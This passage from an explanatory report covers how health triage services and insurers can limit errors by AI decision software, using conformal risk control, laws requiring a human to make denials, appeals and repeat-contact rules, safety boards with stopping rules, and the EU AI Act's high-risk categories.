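*Conformal risk control* is a method for doing this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that it keeps the expected error of almost any model under a chosen limit. A triage service would use it as follows:

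1. Choose the limit on the miss rate, α.
2. Collect n past requests that experts have confirmed needed an expert, along with the system's score for each.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many of these requests the system would have missed. Call this number m.
4. Use the highest threshold at which (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 known cases and a limit of 5%, the service can use the highest threshold that misses at most 9 of them, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%. Nine misses out of 199 is 4.5%, so the method tunes the system to a miss rate slightly below the limit, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains.

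The added 1 stands for the next person who needs an expert. If that person resembles the other 199, their score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The system misses them only if their score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10/200. This reasoning holds even if the scores are poor estimates of need, although a poor model will have to refer many more people to meet the limit.

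The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 cases the service might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate will probably be between 2.4% and 8.4%, and there is a 46% chance it exceeds 5%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts such average guarantees with stricter ones that hold with high probability. To be 95% sure of staying under 5%, the service could allow only 4 misses among the 199 cases instead of 9.

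The method also assumes that future cases will come from the same mix of people as the known ones. A flu epidemic, a new group of patients or an update to the model can break this assumption, so the service should recalculate the threshold after any such change. The supplier must not train the model on the cases used to set the threshold, because the model would do better on them than on new ones.

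The guarantee also assumes that a lower threshold never causes more misses. This is true of the software, but extra referrals might tire experts so much that they overlook people they would otherwise have recognised. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail completely if more caution sometimes increases the error.

The known cases must include people whose requests the system closed. Suppose the service in the example uses only the 160 people in need whom the system referred. The system misses none of them at the present threshold. The formula allows 7 misses, because (7 + 1)/(160 + 1) is just under 5%, so the service would raise the threshold. The system would then miss those 7 as well as the original 40, for a miss rate of 23.5%, while the service believed the rate was under 5%.

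The best way to collect known cases is to run the system silently before launch. After launch, the service can add misses from random audits, but must give them extra weight. If experts check 600 of 8,500 closed requests, each miss they find stands for about 14. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a weighted version of the formula, which also counts the next person at the full weight of about 14. With one month's 160 referred cases and 3 audited misses, that person alone could account for 6.5% of the total weight, so the method cannot guarantee 5% without referring everyone below the old threshold. A year of audits would supply enough cases to avoid this.

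A service can set separate limits for children, for people with chest pain or for speakers of each language. If it uses one threshold for everyone, it should take the lowest that any group requires. If a group has a 5% limit and fewer than 19 known cases, even a threshold that misses none of them can't satisfy the formula, so the service has to refer the whole group.

Meeting the limit may also take more expert time than the service has. In the example, a 5% limit allows 10 misses, but a 1% referral threshold leaves 20. To find 10 more of the people who need help, experts would have to review over 1,000 more requests, each with less than a 1% chance of need. Total referrals would exceed 3,500, more than twice what the experts have time for.

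A better model would reduce the number of needless referrals. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used software that outlines growths in images of the gut, and set a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that it missed. It missed 9.9% on average. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) trained similar software to account for such a limit, which reduced false alarms by 23–42% while keeping misses at the chosen level. These tests counted parts of an image rather than patients, so they don't show how many needless referrals a triage service would avoid.

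### Automating approvals but not denials

Even with a lower threshold, software can still close requests on its own. *One-sided automation* limits which decisions the software can make. It may approve a treatment or raise a patient's urgency, but only a person may deny the treatment or lower the urgency.

Several American states require this of health insurers. *California SB 1120* (2024) lets a plan's staff approve a request, but only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional can deny or change it. Washington adopted a similar rule in 2026 and requires reviewers to consider the patient's own clinical history, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

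Other laws forbid an insurer only from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Nebraska's is an example, according to the American Medical Association. Iowa's, which took effect in July 2026, covers decisions to delay or downgrade a request as well as to deny it, the National Law Review reports. Covering delays matters because software that leaves a request unanswered can do the same harm as software that denies it. Four states passed similar laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more laws on AI in insurance, one of which excludes employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

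Medicare requires a physician or another qualified professional to review any denial on medical grounds before a Medicare Advantage plan issues it. The plan must also base its decision on the patient's individual circumstances. Alabama's 2026 law largely copies Medicare's rules on AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The law requires insurers to use the medical history that the treating provider presents and to certify every year that their AI does not rely on group datasets. An insurer that stopped paying for a nursing stay only because similar patients had left after 16.6 days would break such a rule.

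Nobody appears to have published a study of whether these laws reduced wrong denials, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. UnitedHealthcare says its software could only approve requests, yet its denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled in three years. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, clinicians have to review every denial, yet one contractor denied more requests than it approved. Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?* describes an industry survey in which every insurer that responded said it did not use AI to deny care on medical grounds without a clinician's review. If that is true, the laws mostly require what insurers already do.

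One-sided automation also does not prevent mistakes by experts. In the calls from north-west England, only nurses could lower a patient's urgency after the first step, and the share of hospital inpatients rated too low roughly tripled. The rule does make a qualified person responsible for the decision, which may discourage careless denials and makes them easier to challenge.

A common objection is that a reviewer can satisfy the law with a hurried signature. Arizona tries to prevent this by requiring the medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement. But regulators cannot observe judgement directly, so they have to look for signs of it.

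Work records can show how little time doctors spend reviewing denials. A doctor who signs 400 denials in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each. Reviewers could easily evade a minimum review time by leaving files open, so a regulator should also test them with requests that the software has wrongly marked for denial. California's regulators already audit insurers' AI systems and can penalise wilful violations, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that Utah will require insurers to publish their approval and denial statistics from January 2027. These could reveal a sudden rise in denials, provided they separate kinds of care. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that a federal executive order may weaken enforcement of the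 state laws.

How much expert time a one-sided rule takes depends on how many requests the software can approve. If it correctly approves 80 of every 100 insurance requests, reviewers have to read only 20. In triage, however, most people do not need an expert, and the rule leaves that decision to a person. In the running example, somebody would have to check all 8,500 closed requests. At one minute each, the checks would take 142 hours a month, compared with 250 hours for the 1,500 referrals if each takes ten minutes. With only a minute per request, reviewers are also likely to give the hurried signatures that critics fear.

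A triage service can still use a weaker form of the rule, in which simple questions about danger signs set a minimum urgency that the AI can raise but only a clinician can lower. This would prevent the AI from dismissing an emergency that the questions had identified, though it could still miss emergencies in people who had none of the listed signs.

### Direct routes, appeals and repeat contact

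People often have information about their condition that the software lacks. A service can use that information by letting anyone ask for an expert after the system has closed their request, without having to persuade a chatbot first.

In the example service's records, 300 of the 8,500 people whose requests the system closed insisted on seeing an expert, and 10 of them needed one. That is 3.3%, about seven times the rate among all closed requests. Sending these people directly to an expert would take 30 reviews per miss corrected, compared with 50 for lowering the threshold from 4% to 1%. But it would not correct the other 30 misses, because those people did not ask for an expert.

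Patients who do not ask may be too ill, speak the language poorly, or believe that the system's answer is final. Some also lack the confidence to challenge medical advice. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review that found that younger, richer and better-educated people use online consultations more. A direct route available only in an app would probably favour the same people.

Such a route can increase inequality even while it reduces misses overall. Suppose two groups each have 100 people who need an expert, and the system misses 20 in each. If 8 of those missed in the first group use the direct route but only 2 in the second do, the miss rates fall from 20% to 12% and 18%. Both groups are better off, but their miss rates now differ by six percentage points. The service should therefore offer the route by telephone and in person as well as online, and let relatives or carers use it.

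Automatic referral on *repeat contact* requires less of the patient. The service could send anyone who contacts it again within seven days about the same problem to an expert, whatever score the software gives. This rule would have sent the seriously ill people who kept ringing NHS 111 during the pandemic to a clinician by their second call.

To apply the rule, the service has to recognise when contacts concern the same patient. A patient may use the app on Monday, ring on Tuesday and have a daughter ring from her own telephone on Wednesday. The description of the problem may also change as it gets worse, so the service should match contacts by patient without requiring the same symptom each time. Some people will learn that asking twice gets them a doctor. As they do, the share of repeat contacts that need an expert will fall, which can be checked in the experts' records.

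Neither rule helps a person who follows bad advice and never contacts the service again. The service could message people it nearly referred the next day and ask whether they feel worse. Staff would then call those who don't reply, because they may have recovered or may be too ill to answer. This takes staff time but little expert time unless the call reveals a problem.

In insurance, the equivalent of a direct route is an appeal. Undark reports that Medicare Advantage plans reversed 81% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed in 2024, but patients who were denied nursing facility care appealed only 18% of the time. Appeals also take time. In a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, 41% of people who had been denied coverage said the denial delayed their care, and more than a quarter said their health problem got worse.

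An insurer could remove the burden of appealing by having a doctor who did not make the first decision review every denial of a nursing stay. For every 100 denials, this would add 82 reviews to the 18 that already take place. CVS's estimates put its staff cost at about $76 per request, so the extra reviews might cost about $6,200. Even if a doctor's review cost twice as much, the total would be less than the $16,000 price of one average stay. But the insurer would also have to pay for the stays that the reviewing doctors approved, so a regulator would probably have to require these reviews.

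### Who sets the threshold and who can stop the system

A manager with a budget to meet can undo any of these corrections by raising the threshold again. One safeguard is to give control of the threshold to someone who does not gain from fewer referrals, such as a clinical safety board. The manager would decide how many expert reviews to pay for, and the board would decide how many misses are acceptable.

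If the two decisions conflict, both sides have to acknowledge it. In the running example, the board might limit the miss rate to 10%, which requires 2,500 reviews, while the budget pays for only 1,500. The budget holder can then find money for another 1,000 reviews or ask the board to accept a miss rate of 20% and publish the reason. If the decisions are not kept separate, a manager can settle the conflict by changing a number that patients never see.

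NHS Pathways has a partial version of this arrangement, since an independent group of clinicians oversees its questions. NHS England still made it harder to get an ambulance during the pandemic. A safety board therefore needs control over extra checks and scripts as well as the threshold. No study appears to compare miss rates under separate and combined control.

Separating control of the referral threshold from control of the budget also has risks. A board that doesn't pay for referrals may demand far too many, and the queue will then delay urgent patients. A budget holder who cannot change the threshold can still cut expert hours by leaving posts vacant. The board should therefore see waiting times and needless referrals as well as missed cases, and the budget holder should need the board's agreement before cutting expert hours.

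Before launch, while nobody depends on the system yet, the board also needs to agree on a rule for stopping it. Suppose the board accepts 40 misses a month and wants to stop the system if misses double to 80. Experts check 600 of the 8,500 closed requests each month, so they would expect to find about three misses at the accepted level.

| Audit period | Stop if experts find | Chance of stopping at 40 misses a month | Chance of stopping at 80 misses a month |
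|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 600 requests | 7 or more misses | about 3% | 34% |
| Three months, 1,800 requests | 15 or more misses | about 3% | 71% |

A monthly rule would usually fail to detect that misses had doubled. The three-month rule would usually detect it, but only after many more people had come to harm. The board can use both rules and add a faster one for serious events. For example, it could suspend automatic closure for all patients with chest pain as soon as experts confirm that the system sent home someone with an obvious heart attack.

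A service can stop using an AI system only if it has something to replace it. If 10,000 requests arrive each month and experts can review 1,500, switching the software off would create a queue that they could never clear. The service could instead return to an earlier version, lower the referral threshold for the conditions that caused concern, or go back to call handlers with fixed questions. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend version control and audit logs, which would make it easier to find and reverse the change that caused the problem. A buyer who dismissed the call handlers to pay for the AI may be unable to stop using it, even if audits show that it refers too few cases.

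### When the service needs more experts

Software that chooses which people experts see can't increase the number they have time to see. If 200 people need an expert and there is time for only 150 reviews, at least 50 of them will go without one, even if the software is perfect. Changing the referral threshold may change who those people are, but it won't reduce the shortage of reviews.

The running example is less extreme, because 1,500 reviews would be more than enough if the software could identify the 200 people perfectly. The present model can't, so the options are to accept 40 misses, find a better model or add reviews.

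Most of the other remedies also require more experts. Lowering the threshold to 1% adds 1,000 reviews a month, the direct route up to 300, and the random audit 600. These add up to 1,900 reviews to the present 1,500 and, at ten minutes each, would take up to about 317 hours a month, or roughly two full-time clinicians. A buyer who hoped to save expert time may be reluctant to hire, but by the earlier calculation of what that time is worth, the first 1,000 of these reviews would prevent harm worth twice the time they take.

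Recruitment can be slow, and Alamoudi and colleagues note that the primary care workforce has not grown as fast as demand. New experts may not reduce misses by much if they work to different standards, as the nurses in north-west England did. Training them and regularly comparing their decisions would help the service get more from each hire. If a service still cannot find enough experts, it should state openly which needs it will not meet, so that patients can at least object to the rationing or seek help elsewhere.

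### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on "high-risk" systems. It defines these partly through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III and partly through the existing product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the Act would apply to different systems.

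| Use of the AI system | High-risk? | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls, or patients in an emergency department, if the system is not a medical device | Yes, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage by a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment | Yes, Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Deciding whether a person is eligible for public health care | Yes, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
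| Assessing risk or setting prices for health insurance | Yes, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Checking claims under a private health insurance policy | Not under the insurance heading | |
| Scheduling medical appointments | Not under the emergency heading | |

The European Commission took comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 23 July 2026, so the final version may differ.

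The draft leaves a large gap in its treatment of insurance. It excludes software that checks whether a claim is valid under the policy's terms, because such software neither sets prices nor assesses the customer's risk. Prior authorization also compares a request with the policy's terms, so software that helps a private insurer deny a nursing stay might be exempt from the high-risk duties that the same software would have to meet in a public health scheme.

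For public schemes, the draft covers referral. A system that assesses applications for health care and recommends which ones need closer examination is high-risk, even if a member of staff decides to send them on. A system that only identifies which office should handle an application is not high-risk. A supplier cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to a passage from the draft quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

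Suppliers must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. According to CPME (2025), which represents European doctors, organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions, provide human oversight, monitor how the system works and in some cases inform the people it affects. Validaitor, a company that sells compliance services, says health-care organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A buyer who wants to compare a full year of audits needs to keep them longer. None of these duties sets a maximum miss rate or requires a random audit of closed requests, so a buyer still has to put both in the contract.

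Enforcement will also be uneven. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need outside assessment, so suppliers of emergency triage and benefits software will assess their own products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, which could discourage suppliers from making major corrections to them. High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

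Annex III does not list content moderation, but the Digital Services Act already gives users a right to complain. Online platforms, except small ones, must give people at least six months to challenge a moderation decision, free of charge. The right covers people whose posts a platform removed and people whose reports of illegal content it rejected. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise complaints and may not decide them by automated means alone.

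This rule would now forbid a platform from letting software alone reject an EU user's complaint, as Meta's software did with the 2023 appeal about Holocaust denial. It still allows software to close the original report, so a moderator may never see the report unless the person who made it complains. It also sets no minimum time for reviewing each complaint, so a reviewer could hurriedly sign off on the software's decision, as under the American insurance laws.
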